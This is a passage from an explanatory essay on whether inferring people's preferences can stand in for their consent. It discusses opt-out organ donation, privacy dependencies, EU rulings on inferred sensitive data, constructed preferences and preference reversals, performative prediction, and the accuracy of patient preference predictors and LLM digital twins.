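Inference can help to carry out a decision that someone has actually made. Enoch discusses a composer who seems to have written a wrong note. Correcting it may respect her sovereignty, because it helps produce the piece she decided to write. But if she insists that the note is right, changing it does not respect her sovereignty. Similarly, a search engine that corrects a misspelt film title is interpreting a request, and the user can reject the correction.

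Enoch reports an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. A correct prediction that he would agree to lend it therefore doesn't show that he is content for you to take it. If you take it, he loses something he cares about, which is being asked, so Dworkin's claim that the bleeding man lost nothing by not being consulted doesn't extend to everyone who would have said yes.

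A defender of prediction can reply that we should predict how he would feel about being left out of the decision. This is an improvement, because we would then leave the colleague's book alone and perhaps borrow from someone more easygoing. It may be enough for minor acts, since few people would object to a stranger gently waking a sleeping passenger at the last stop. But when a decision clearly belongs to someone, it also seems to be up to her whether others must ask her, and predicting her attitude does not settle that for her.

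Enoch leaves open why sovereignty matters. If it matters only because people who make their own decisions usually live more in line with their values, a very accurate predictor would remove much of the reason for asking them. But the salt example suggests that sovereignty also matters independently, because the father has a complaint even though none of his deep values is at stake. Someone who considers that complaint trivial will find the prediction view more attractive.

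### Organ donation and the meaning of silence

Organ donation tests the consent view on a large scale, because most British law on it now treats silence as agreement. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Opt out legislation reports* lists the changes, which began in Wales in December 2015 and reached England in May 2020, Scotland in March 2021 and Northern Ireland in June 2023. The law treats adults who die in the nation where they normally live as having agreed to donate unless they said otherwise. It exempts people who lacked the capacity to understand the system.

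One way to defend such a law is to presume that people who recorded nothing would have agreed, since most of the public supports donation. A footnote in *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent* (Saunders 2023) shows the problem with relying on this kind of imputed preference. Imagine a country where people must sign up to donate and 99% have done so. A surgeon removes a dead patient's organs without checking the register, because the patient had almost certainly signed up. Saunders calls the surgeon irresponsible. A preference predictor is unlikely to be more than 99% accurate, but even the 99% sign-up rate does not show that this patient had agreed.

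Saunders points out that an opt-out law need not rely on any presumption. Some philosophers argue that the dead have weaker rights over their bodies than the living, so doctors need only the absence of an objection. Others argue that people who stay silent have actually consented, a view Saunders defended in an earlier paper, *Opt-out organ donation without presumptions* (Saunders, 2012). Consent is an act, so presuming that someone has consented doesn't make it true. But in the right conditions, failing to object can itself be the act. When the chair of a meeting asks for objections and nobody speaks, those present have agreed to the proposal.

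Silence isn't consent if a person didn't know they were being asked. Critics of opt-out organ donation laws make this objection, citing evidence that the public knows little about donation, and others add that England changed its law while most public attention was on the coronavirus pandemic. Saunders replies that governments can fix this, for instance by writing to every adult, so that people who stay silent know what they are agreeing to. He also doubts that making everyone tick yes or no would lead to better informed consent, because people often tick boxes about website cookies without reading them.

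This is a good defence of opt-out laws in principle, but it is harder to apply to a particular patient who has died. She may have stayed silent because she was happy to donate, because she did not know about the law, or because she disliked thinking about death, and the register does not show which. Almost 29 million people in the UK have registered as donors, and NHS Blood and Transplant reported in 2025 that 2.7 million, or 4% of the population, had opted out. About half the population, including children, has therefore recorded no decision.

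British hospitals go ahead with donation only if the family supports it, even when the law presumes the patient's consent. According to NHS Blood and Transplant (2026), the presumption applied in 1,092 cases in the year to March 2026, and families declined to support donation in 602 of them. When families knew that their relative had wanted to donate, almost 90% supported it. Some of this difference may arise because people who register tend to come from families that already favour donation. Still, we would expect such a difference if relatives regard a recorded decision as the patient's own and a legal presumption as someone else's guess about what the patient wanted.

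In another 167 cases, a person had registered a decision to donate or told their family about it, and the family overruled it. The person had consented, so a surgeon who took their organs would not have wronged them. But consent only permits an act. As Enoch notes, it may leave open whether the act will happen, so it doesn't quite give the person the final say.

### Refusing when other people have shared

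Someone who objects to inferences about her often can't prevent them by keeping her own data private, because other people's data also reveal facts about her. Solon Barocas and Karen Levy, in *Privacy Dependencies* (2020), sort these cases by what connects her to those people.

Data that other people share can be used to draw conclusions about a person who withholds her own. She may have a tie to them, as when a friend uploads an address book with her number in it. She may resemble them. Suppose a thousand volunteers tell a shop about their health, and nine in ten of those who buy a certain combination of products turn out to be pregnant. The shop can now apply the pattern to any customer who buys the same things. Her refusal to join the study would remove only one row from a table of a thousand, leaving the pattern the same. Or she may differ from them. If careful drivers accept tracking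 devices in return for cheaper insurance, an insurer may conclude that drivers who refuse are careless and treat her refusal as evidence against her.

Matrix completion also relies on resemblance between people. A newcomer can decline to rate anything, but she can't withdraw the shared dimensions of taste that the system has already estimated from other people's ratings.

This is awkward for the consent view because the volunteers were entitled to describe their own health. If they had needed permission from everyone they resembled, nobody could have disclosed anything. Consent is also a way of waiving rights, so it matters only where a person has a right to waive. Someone who sees you limping and concludes that your knee hurts has not wronged you, although you never agreed to the conclusion. A defender of the consent view therefore needs to say which inferences people have a right against,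 or else require consent only for what others do with an inference, not for forming it.

### What European law protects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people such a right for certain subjects. It prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal, among other things, a person's health, political opinions, religious beliefs or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

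In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided, in case C-184/20, that this protection extends to facts that others can only infer. Lithuania required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and a public commission put information from the declarations online. The information could include the name of a husband, wife or partner. Readers can usually infer someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, so the court held that publishing the name counted as processing sensitive data.

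Later rulings were similarly broad. In a 2023 case about Meta (C-252/21), the court said the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. In 2024, it held in case C-21/23 that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even though the customer may be buying for someone else. A leaked draft of the European Commission's 2025 reforms would have limited the protection to data that reveal sensitive facts directly. The Commission left that change out of the proposal it published in November 2025. The published proposal would, however, add an exception for sensitive data that remain in AI systems and their training data despite efforts to avoid collecting them.

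These rulings do not require consent for every inference about a person's preferences. A taste for thrillers is not sensitive data, and consent is only one of six legal grounds for using ordinary personal data. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protected people much better against the collection of their data than against the conclusions organisations drew from it. They proposed a new right covering high-risk inferences, which are those that invade privacy or damage reputations, are hard to verify, and are used for important decisions.

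Under their proposal, an organisation would have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the method is statistically reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference. This would help a woman whom a bank had refused a loan because of her browsing history, but it would not give her a veto, because an inference can be reasonable, reliable and relevant without her agreement. The proposal combines the prediction view's emphasis on accuracy with a demand for justification, and it does not require consent from everyone a statistical pattern describes, which would be impossible to get.

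### Accurate and unwelcome

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied how people react when they see what a language model can infer about them. They recruited 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and built a tool that extracted facts from each person's exported conversations, then drew conclusions the user had not stated. For example, it might infer from a request for help with a sick note that someone feels under pressure at work.

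Participants explored the results for about fifteen minutes. Each picked one inference from each of six categories, such as interests, relationships and goals, and the tool added the most sensitive remaining inference from each category. Every participant had twelve inferences to rate except one, who had eleven, for a total of 215. They rated each inference on five-point scales for accuracy, usefulness and their comfort with it, among other things.

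Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate. Fifteen of these made them uncomfortable, including one about legal records and gender identity and another about unpublished research. In a separate comparison, they judged 23 of the 166 not worth the system having. One woman agreed with an inference about how she plans things but could not see why the system would need it. The two sets of inferences may overlap, so we can't add them.

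Accuracy mattered to these users. They were uncomfortable with about two-thirds of the inferences they rated as inaccurate (22 inferences), compared with 9% of those they rated as accurate. Average comfort was high, at 4.0 out of 5, and people reported more curiosity than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Comfort also depended on who would use an inference. It averaged 3.75 if the AI company used the inference to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to choose advertisements, and 2.34 if other companies' tools used it to act for the person. The inferences were the same in all three cases, so differences in accuracy cannot explain the gap. Participants often explained it in terms of consent, saying they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others. But the questions changed the use along with the user, so the ratings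 don't show which mattered more.

The study is small, and its participants were mostly young and familiar with AI. They had also volunteered to let a tool analyse their conversations, so people who strongly object to such inferences were probably underrepresented. But half of the inferences were chosen because the tool had scored them as sensitive, so a typical inference might cause less discomfort. A high comfort rating also does not amount to permission, because a participant, like Pallikkathayil's colleague, might be comfortable with a use and still want the company to ask first.

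In a study by Monteiro and colleagues, participants wanted to approve each action that an outside tool took on their behalf, but the researchers warn that so many requests could become unmanageable. They also doubt that sharing less would solve the problem, because users find it hard to anticipate what a model could infer from the information they do share.

People can reduce how often they are asked for consent by delegating. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, explains that in European law an AI agent that clicks "I agree" generally binds its user only within the authority she has granted, unless it appears to have more. Suppose she authorises an agent to spend up to €100 on groceries. It can then choose them by inferring her tastes, even from other shoppers' data, because she has given it that authority. It still has to ask before spending €150, even if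 it correctly predicts that she would be happy to spend that much.

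## The view that many preferences do not exist until someone is asked

An agent that infers someone's preferences assumes that she already has them. She probably does have preferences about bread and coffee. But if the agent has to choose between two health insurance plans for her, she may never have considered how much cover she would give up for a lower price, and her answer might depend on how the agent words the question.

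Defenders of the construction view think people often have no preference until someone asks for one. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) writes that people have no "master list" of preferences to consult when they decide about important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar things, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. They build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to their attention. Slovic quotes an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls the pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. If preferences are like the third umpire's pitches, there may be no preference for an inference to match before someone asks.

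### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking about a preference get the same answer. If you prefer one bet to another, you should also want more money to give it up. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) showed that people often break this rule. One of the study's safer bets had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. It was paired with a long shot that had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets are worth about $3.95 on average.

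They had 173 students choose between such bets and, about an hour later, name the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of these, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safer bet. They felt as strongly about these choices as about the ones that agreed with their prices, so indifference does not explain the result.

The students' bets were imaginary. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where people gambled their own money. Most chips were worth only 5 cents, but one player finished $83.50 ahead and another lost $82.75. Players first chose between pairs of bets and played the ones they chose. They then saw each bet alone and named a selling price. The dealer generated a random offer and bought the bet if the offer was at least as high as the price. Otherwise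 the player had to play it. Under this rule, players do best by naming exactly what a bet is worth to them.

With bets that favoured the player, people chose the safer one in 229 of 484 comparisons. In 185 of those 229 cases (81%), they put a higher price on the long shot. When they had chosen the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 10% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that no reasonable rate of careless mistakes would produce this pattern. They suggest that someone naming a price starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the odds, but not by enough. Choosing between bets has no such starting point, so the odds count for more.

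Slovic describes a later study that shows how this can mislead someone who infers preferences. When asked to choose between two road safety programmes, 67% of people chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. The researchers used each answer to infer which programme that person would choose, and only 4% of these inferred choices were for the programme that saved more lives.

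In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding about bets. They designed their experiments to avoid thirteen possible flaws, including that the earlier experimenters were psychologists, but people still reversed their preferences. Other economists later eliminated the reversals in markets where people decided repeatedly, saw the results and lost a lot of money if their choices were inconsistent.

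Reversals alone don't prove that people had no preference beforehand, since someone might have one but report it badly when asked for a price. In 1972 Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that the strategies behind reversals may do an injustice to a person's "underlying system of values", which assumes that she has one. Slovic reports that most reversals come from overpricing the long shot, but the price is too high only compared with the choice, which doesn't show that the choice is the true preference. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of an interview, a student had chosen the safer bet three times and priced the long shot higher three times. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and his choices, he said he was.

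If people construct preferences while answering, whoever asks the question helps to construct them. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who drew this conclusion about informed consent in medicine. A doctor who explains the options and asks for a decision is influencing what the patient wants, and should do so consciously and without dominating her. This complicates the consent view, because what a patient consents to may depend on how the doctor described the treatment.

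### Asking the same moral question again

Reversals appear when researchers change how they ask a question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) instead repeated the same questions. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight facts, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session, with the facts and patients in a new order each time. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, according to the paper's extended version.

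On average, people departed from their own most frequent answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when almost all the facts favoured the same patient. The 20% rate shows more inconsistency than it seems to, because someone who flipped a coin for all six answers in three sessions would depart from her most frequent answer only 34% of the time on average. That rate is below 50% because her most frequent answer would be whichever one the coin happened to favour.

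Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight that person gave each fact. They then checked how often the models for the same person agreed about new comparisons. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Fitting each model to just 60 answers is bound to produce some disagreement, but would not explain why disagreement grew with time.

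The researchers split people at the median on each kind of stability. The 147 people who were stable on both came to rely more on the fact that mattered most to them. The 153 who were unstable on both used many facts and kept changing how much weight they gave each one.

This instability limits how accurate any predictor can be. If a woman picks patient A 80% of the time, a system that always predicts A will be right 80% of the time, and no other fixed prediction can do better. The best possible average accuracy for the six repeated comparisons is therefore between about 80% and 94%, even with unlimited data about each person. A system could exceed this only with information about why people answer differently on different occasions. Models trained on each person's own answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for those who were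 stable on both. Models for the unstable group also tended to get worse as time passed after training.

Researchers who study recommender systems call a similar limit the magic barrier. In *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, Jasberg and Sizov (2017) had people rate film trailers several times, and only 35% gave consistent ratings. If someone gives a trailer 3 stars half the time and 4 stars the other half, the best prediction is 3.5, which is always wrong by half a star. Some of the error in the Netflix contest may have been impossible to remove.

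A changed answer doesn't show that a person had no preference. She may have been tired, or she may have changed her mind for good reasons. The people who came to rely on fewer facts could have been losing concentration or working out what they believed. Keswani and colleagues say that developers should ignore changes that come from tiredness or inattention and respect those that come from reflection, but that choices alone rarely show which has happened. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem in telling wants from mistakes. Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons. That should help, although in the extended version, people with the steadiest answers often said more facts had mattered to them than their choices reflected.

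### When acting on a guess makes it true

Suppose a listener has no preference between jazz and folk, but a music service predicts jazz and fills nine-tenths of her playlist with it. She plays whatever comes up, so nine-tenths of her listening is jazz. When engineers retrain the system on her history, it predicts jazz again, and this prediction is accurate only because the service acted on the first one.

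Computer scientists call this performative prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives music playlists as an example. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that acting on a prediction can also make it false. For instance, the listener might get so tired of jazz that she stops playing it.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) describes a distinction that Perdomo and colleagues drew in 2020 between the model that best fits the data its own use produces and the model that is best to use. The two can differ because another model would have produced different data. Retraining could keep confirming the jazz prediction even if the listener would have been happier with a mixture.

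So far only her behaviour has changed. After a year of jazz she may come to love it, and the service will then be right about her taste too. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* cites research showing that users drift towards recommended content under some conditions, and that training recommenders on data from people who have already seen recommendations makes users' behaviour more alike without making them better off. If the listener would have come to love folk just as much, predicting that she would love jazz gave the service no reason to choose it over folk. Hannah's doctors likewise could not choose between treatments by predicting that she would be glad of either.

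People can resist this influence. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) cites surveys in which users say they choose strategically what to watch or read, and psychological theories that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. In its model, users can therefore ignore recommendations to protect their "innate preferences". This assumption seems reasonable for someone who already had settled tastes, but our listener had no preference to return to.

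### Treating preferences as something a system changes

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that AI developers stop treating preferences as a fixed target. They argue that a system people use for long periods will influence what those people want, whether or not anyone intends it, so developers should model and limit this influence.

In one model of a person interacting with an AI, her preferences are a quantity θ that changes over time, along with her beliefs and the state of the world. At each step, all three depend on their previous values, on what the AI does, and on how designers have set up the interaction, including how it presents options. θ has layers, which range from passing wants and practical goals to her general values and the commitments that form part of her identity.

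The system should try to improve her well-being over the whole period, subject to five constraints. It should avoid setting her layers of preference against one another, for example by feeding an urge that undermines a commitment. When she looks back at the end, she should still endorse what happened. The system should not shift her preferences too far or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

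For the limit on influence, Kanwal and Tran compare her expected preferences under the system with those she would have under some baseline:

Δₜ = d(E[θₜ] with the system, E[θₜ] under the baseline)

Here d is the distance between the two sets of preferences at time t. Developers would cap the change at each step and the total over time. The baseline might be minimal intervention or, for a teaching system, a human tutor.

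The limit matters because looking back is a weak test on its own. It uses the preferences our listener has at the end, which the system helped to create, so a service that taught her to love jazz could pass. A stricter rule would let a system act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences she might have. Kanwal and Tran reject that rule because it would often recommend doing nothing.

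They propose a framework but report no experiments, and they leave open the caps, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. Nobody can observe θ directly, so a developer would have to infer both what a person wants now and what she would have wanted without the system. The second inference is harder to check.

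### Telling lasting preferences from improvised ones

A critic of the construction view can reply that some preferences exist before anyone asks about them. Someone who has been a vegetarian for twenty years knows that she doesn't want steak before a waiter offers it, and Enoch's Christian Scientist would refuse blood however the doctor put the question. Lasting commitments also support inferences about new cases. We can be confident that the vegetarian would refuse a beef dish that nobody has invented yet, even though she has never stated a preference about it.

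Constructionists can accept this. Slovic's claim is about complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, and Kanwal and Tran's account includes commitments and values that persist for years. In practice, it matters which kind of preference a system is meant to infer.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) suggests several ways to test whether a preference is settled. Researchers can ask the same question later, reword it, change the order of the options, or ask a related question that involves the same value. A settled preference should usually produce consistent answers and predict what the person does.

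Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these tests to ratings of the kind developers use in RLHF. One person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. They call this a non-attitude, because a routine greeting gives people nothing to have a preference about. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classify this as a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on what she had in mind.

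In a second dataset, people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests said the same thing in different words, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. These figures come from only three pairs of requests, so they are a poor guide to how common each kind of preference is.

The tests can also mislead. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will answer consistently, but developers who meant "informative" will misread her answers. Discarding inconsistent people can also skew the results. In the harm data, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher, and removing highly inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so removing inconsistent people may favor strict people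 as well as thoughtful ones.

An unstable preference may still be worth recording, unlike a non-attitude, where there is no preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, developers can reasonably treat this as a weak preference for A.

Nobody can run these tests on a preference a person has never stated, but developers can run them on her answers to related questions and on other people who did answer the question. If many of those people give a different answer a week later, developers should doubt any confident prediction of what she would say, however much data they have about her.

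## How accurate are inferences about individuals?

If 80 of 100 people would say yes to a question, a program that always predicts yes is 80% accurate. It is wrong about all 20 people who would say no. Its accuracy depends only on how many people would say yes, because it uses no information that distinguishes one person from another.

It can be compared with two other programs. The first uses only the fact that a fifth of people say no, so it predicts no for 20 people chosen at random. The second uses some information about each person. It also predicts no for 20 people, 10 of whom would say no.

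| Program | Right about the 80 who say yes | Right about the 20 who say no | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts yes | 80 | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| Predicts no at random | 64 on average | 4 on average | 68% | 0 |
| Uses personal information | 70 | 10 | 80% | 0.38 |

Correlation across people measures whether a program predicts yes more often for the people who do say yes. It is 1 if every prediction is right and 0 if the predictions have no connection with the answers. It is undefined for a program that always predicts yes, but researchers can count it as 0. The random program gets the total exactly right, so it would be ideal for an opinion poll, but it is the least accurate about individuals. Only the program with personal information can tell people apart, but it is no more accurate than the program that always predicts yes.

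Some researchers also adjust for people's inconsistency by dividing a system's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers, typically two weeks later. They call the result normalised accuracy. If our 100 people repeat themselves 90% of the time, always predicting yes has a normalised accuracy of 0.80/0.90, or 0.89. A reader could take this to mean that the program predicts people's answers almost as well as their own earlier answers do, even though it uses no information about any of them. The score can also exceed 1. If a woman picks A at random 80% of the time and B otherwise, she gives the same answer twice only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so always predicting A for her would score 0.80/0.68, or 1.18.

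### Relatives and patient preference predictors

A systematic review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' choices about 68% of the time, which is the figure usually cited. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* reports that this figure comes from 16 studies, in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates considered 151 hypothetical situations. More than nine-tenths of the situations involved treatment to save or sustain the patient's life. To interpret the 68%, we also need to know how the patients' own answers were divided.

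Bryant, Skolarus and colleagues (2013) interviewed 200 patients in a Michigan emergency department, none of whom had been diagnosed with a stroke, and the surrogate each had chosen. Surrogates were right 96% of the time when asked whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke or no treatment. But 195 patients would have wanted the drug, so predicting yes for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

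Always giving the most common answer would also have been right more often than the surrogates were on the other three questions. It would have been right 90.5% of the time about a procedure to remove the clot, compared with 87% for surrogates. The figures were 78.5% and 74% for joining a standard clinical trial, and 58% and 49% for joining a more complicated one. But nobody had told the surrogates what most patients wanted, and finding that out takes a survey.

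Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. In the first scenario, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so they would have agreed 95.13% of the time even if the surrogates had answered at random in those proportions. Kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved,

κ = (0.9600 − 0.9513) / (1 − 0.9513) = 0.18

where 1 would be perfect agreement. Bryant and colleagues argue that kappa is misleading here, because it can be very low when nearly everyone wants the same thing and surrogates are nearly always right. They prefer a different statistic, which gives 0.96. Both numbers are correct. A hospital that wants to know how often surrogates' decisions go against patients' wishes should look at the 96%, but that figure is little comfort to a patient who would refuse.

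The first working patient preference predictor to use machine learning needs the same comparison. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a large European survey of older people. They trained three models to predict whether someone would want doctors to try to resuscitate them if their heart or breathing stopped. One used demographic facts, another used data that hospitals are likely to hold, and the third used richer information about each person's preferences. The models were right up to 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners.

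In the survey, 58.6% of the 1,430 people analysed in *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life* (Vilpert, Meier and colleagues, 2023) wanted resuscitation, as did 65.2% in another analysis that weighted the answers to represent the population. Always predicting yes would therefore be right roughly 59% to 65% of the time, so the best model did between 5 and 12 percentage points better. Partners were right about 58% of the time, according to *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure about the study. That is no better than always predicting yes, though some partners said they didn't know, and counting those answers as errors would lower their score. The podcast also reports that basic facts such as age and sex were stronger predictors than people's stated values.

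People tended to overestimate how well they knew their partner's wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) studied 667 people from the same survey. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well, but between 35% and 81% were right, depending on the question. People who felt more confident were right more often.

Another question in the survey is closer to the case of S, the young woman whose family disagreed about artificial feeding. Respondents were asked to imagine that doctors thought them very unlikely to regain mental capacity. Vilpert and colleagues found that 92.2% would forgo treatment that only prolonged their lives. A program that always predicted this would be much more accurate than the 70.6% for resuscitation, but it would be wrong about all of the 7.8% who wanted doctors to keep trying.

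All these tests compare predictions with what people say, and people may be badly informed. A 70-year-old in Switzerland whose heart stops outside a hospital has less than an 8% chance of surviving resuscitation and going home. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that only 9.3% of people correctly put the chance at 25% or less. Those who did were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after allowing for age, education and health. A model that learns from the survey also learns the effects of this mistake. It could correctly predict that a man would ask for resuscitation and still be wrong about what he would choose after talking with his doctor.

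Preferences also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their wishes about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. An incapacitated patient can't confirm a prediction, so researchers test predictors on people who can still answer. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people close to losing capacity. Researchers could compare predictions based only on earlier data with what those people say shortly before they lose capacity.

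### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given one person's data and told to answer as that person would. Researchers can test twins on hundreds of questions instead of one or two, and some early results were impressive. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment, in which Park and colleagues had an AI system interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, these twins had a normalised accuracy of 0.83, or 0.86 when the model also had people's survey answers. A model given only demographic facts scored 0.74. The twins scored 0.80 on a personality test and 0.66 on economic games, where people make decisions about money.

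In a second project, Twin-2K-500, 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and finances. The digital twins built from their answers had a raw accuracy of 0.72 and a normalised accuracy of 0.88. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the accuracy with which people reproduced their own answers, about 0.82.

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then gave the Twin-2K-500 twins a harder test. They ran 19 new studies with 1,784 of the original participants, on subjects from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and compared the participants with their twins on 164 outcomes. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the size of the error divided by the scale's range, which gives credit for close answers. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83.

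A system with no information about a person can still score high on this measure. If people's answers were spread evenly along the scale, random guesses would score about 0.67, and always choosing the middle would score about 0.75. Real answers are not spread evenly, so Peng and colleagues measured the baselines directly.

| What the predictor used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
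| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A language model with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The model and all of a person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins were given people's answers to over 500 questions, but they were not clearly more accurate than a model given 14 facts, because the difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The extra data did improve the correlation between the twins' answers and people's, to 0.197. But if both sets of answers follow bell curves, a correlation of that size means the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time.

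The correlation can rise while accuracy stays the same. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people of similar background who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both, missing each rating by one point. Twins with full data might predict 3 and 5, which also misses each rating by one point but correctly shows which person feels less in control. On this question, full data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only rose from 0.892 to 0.907. Such a twin could help a researcher find the people who feel least in control, but it would be poor at estimating how much control any one of them feels.

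Peng and colleagues list five ways in which the twins distort people:

- **Too little individuality.** Twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers of the model with no personal data (0.175 away on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252 away).
- **Stereotyping.** The twins' answers were closest of all to those of the model that knew only demographics (0.132 away), despite everything else they had to go on.
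- **Uneven representation.** Twins were more accurate for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views.
- **Ideological bias.** Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, and were more willing to accept hiring by algorithm.
- **Excessive rationality.** Twins knew facts that their counterparts did not, and avoided some common errors of reasoning. When the researchers repeated a famous experiment on how people stick with a default option, the twins showed the usual effect, but they didn't show it in a new experiment on the same effect. They had probably picked up the famous result from published accounts.

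### Why similar systems get such different results

Some of the differences come from the choice of score. A normalised accuracy of 0.86 and a raw accuracy of 0.748 are on different scales, and the first would be lower without the division used to normalise it. Correlations can also measure different things. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether twins ranked people correctly. Park and colleagues took one person at a time and checked whether the twin ranked that person's answers to different questions correctly, and they reported a much higher correlation.

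The second measure can be high for a system that has no information about any individual. Suppose Ann rates three films 5, 3 and 2, and Ben rates them 4, 3 and 1. If a program predicts 5, 3 and 1 for everyone, its predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with each person's ratings, because Ann and Ben rank the films in the same order. But the program makes the same prediction for both of them on each film, so its predictions can't show which of them liked a film more.

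Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran the Twin-2K-500 tests with several newer models and got accuracies from 67.8% to 72.0%. For the same twins, correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. Correlations within each person were much higher.

Scoring doesn't explain every difference. Kinzinger and Hartmann used the same kinds of measure as Peng and colleagues and got far better results, with accuracies of up to 78.8% and correlations across people of up to 0.590. A correlation of 0.590 would put about 70% of pairs of people in the right order. They built their twins from the German Socio-Economic Panel, which asks people hundreds of questions about their work, family and finances, and tested them on 183 other questions from the panel. Peng and colleagues wrote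 new studies on unfamiliar subjects. Someone's satisfaction with her income is presumably easier to predict from her satisfaction with her job than from her performance on a logic puzzle.

Better models seem a less likely explanation. Peng and colleagues tried other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and varied the settings, but their best correlation was 0.232. The newer models in Zhang and Ma's tests were no more accurate than the original twins. But one of them, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of 16 common biases in human judgment, while the others reproduced between 5 and 7, so some distortions may be easier to correct than others.

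The interview experiment is harder to interpret because, as Peng and colleagues point out, its data are not public, so other researchers can't check how much the interviews had already covered the subjects of the test questions. The comparison with demographics is still informative, because everyone answered the same survey. The two-hour interviews raised the score from 0.74 to 0.83, which is a real gain, but most of the 0.83 was available without them.

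### When a person's history helps

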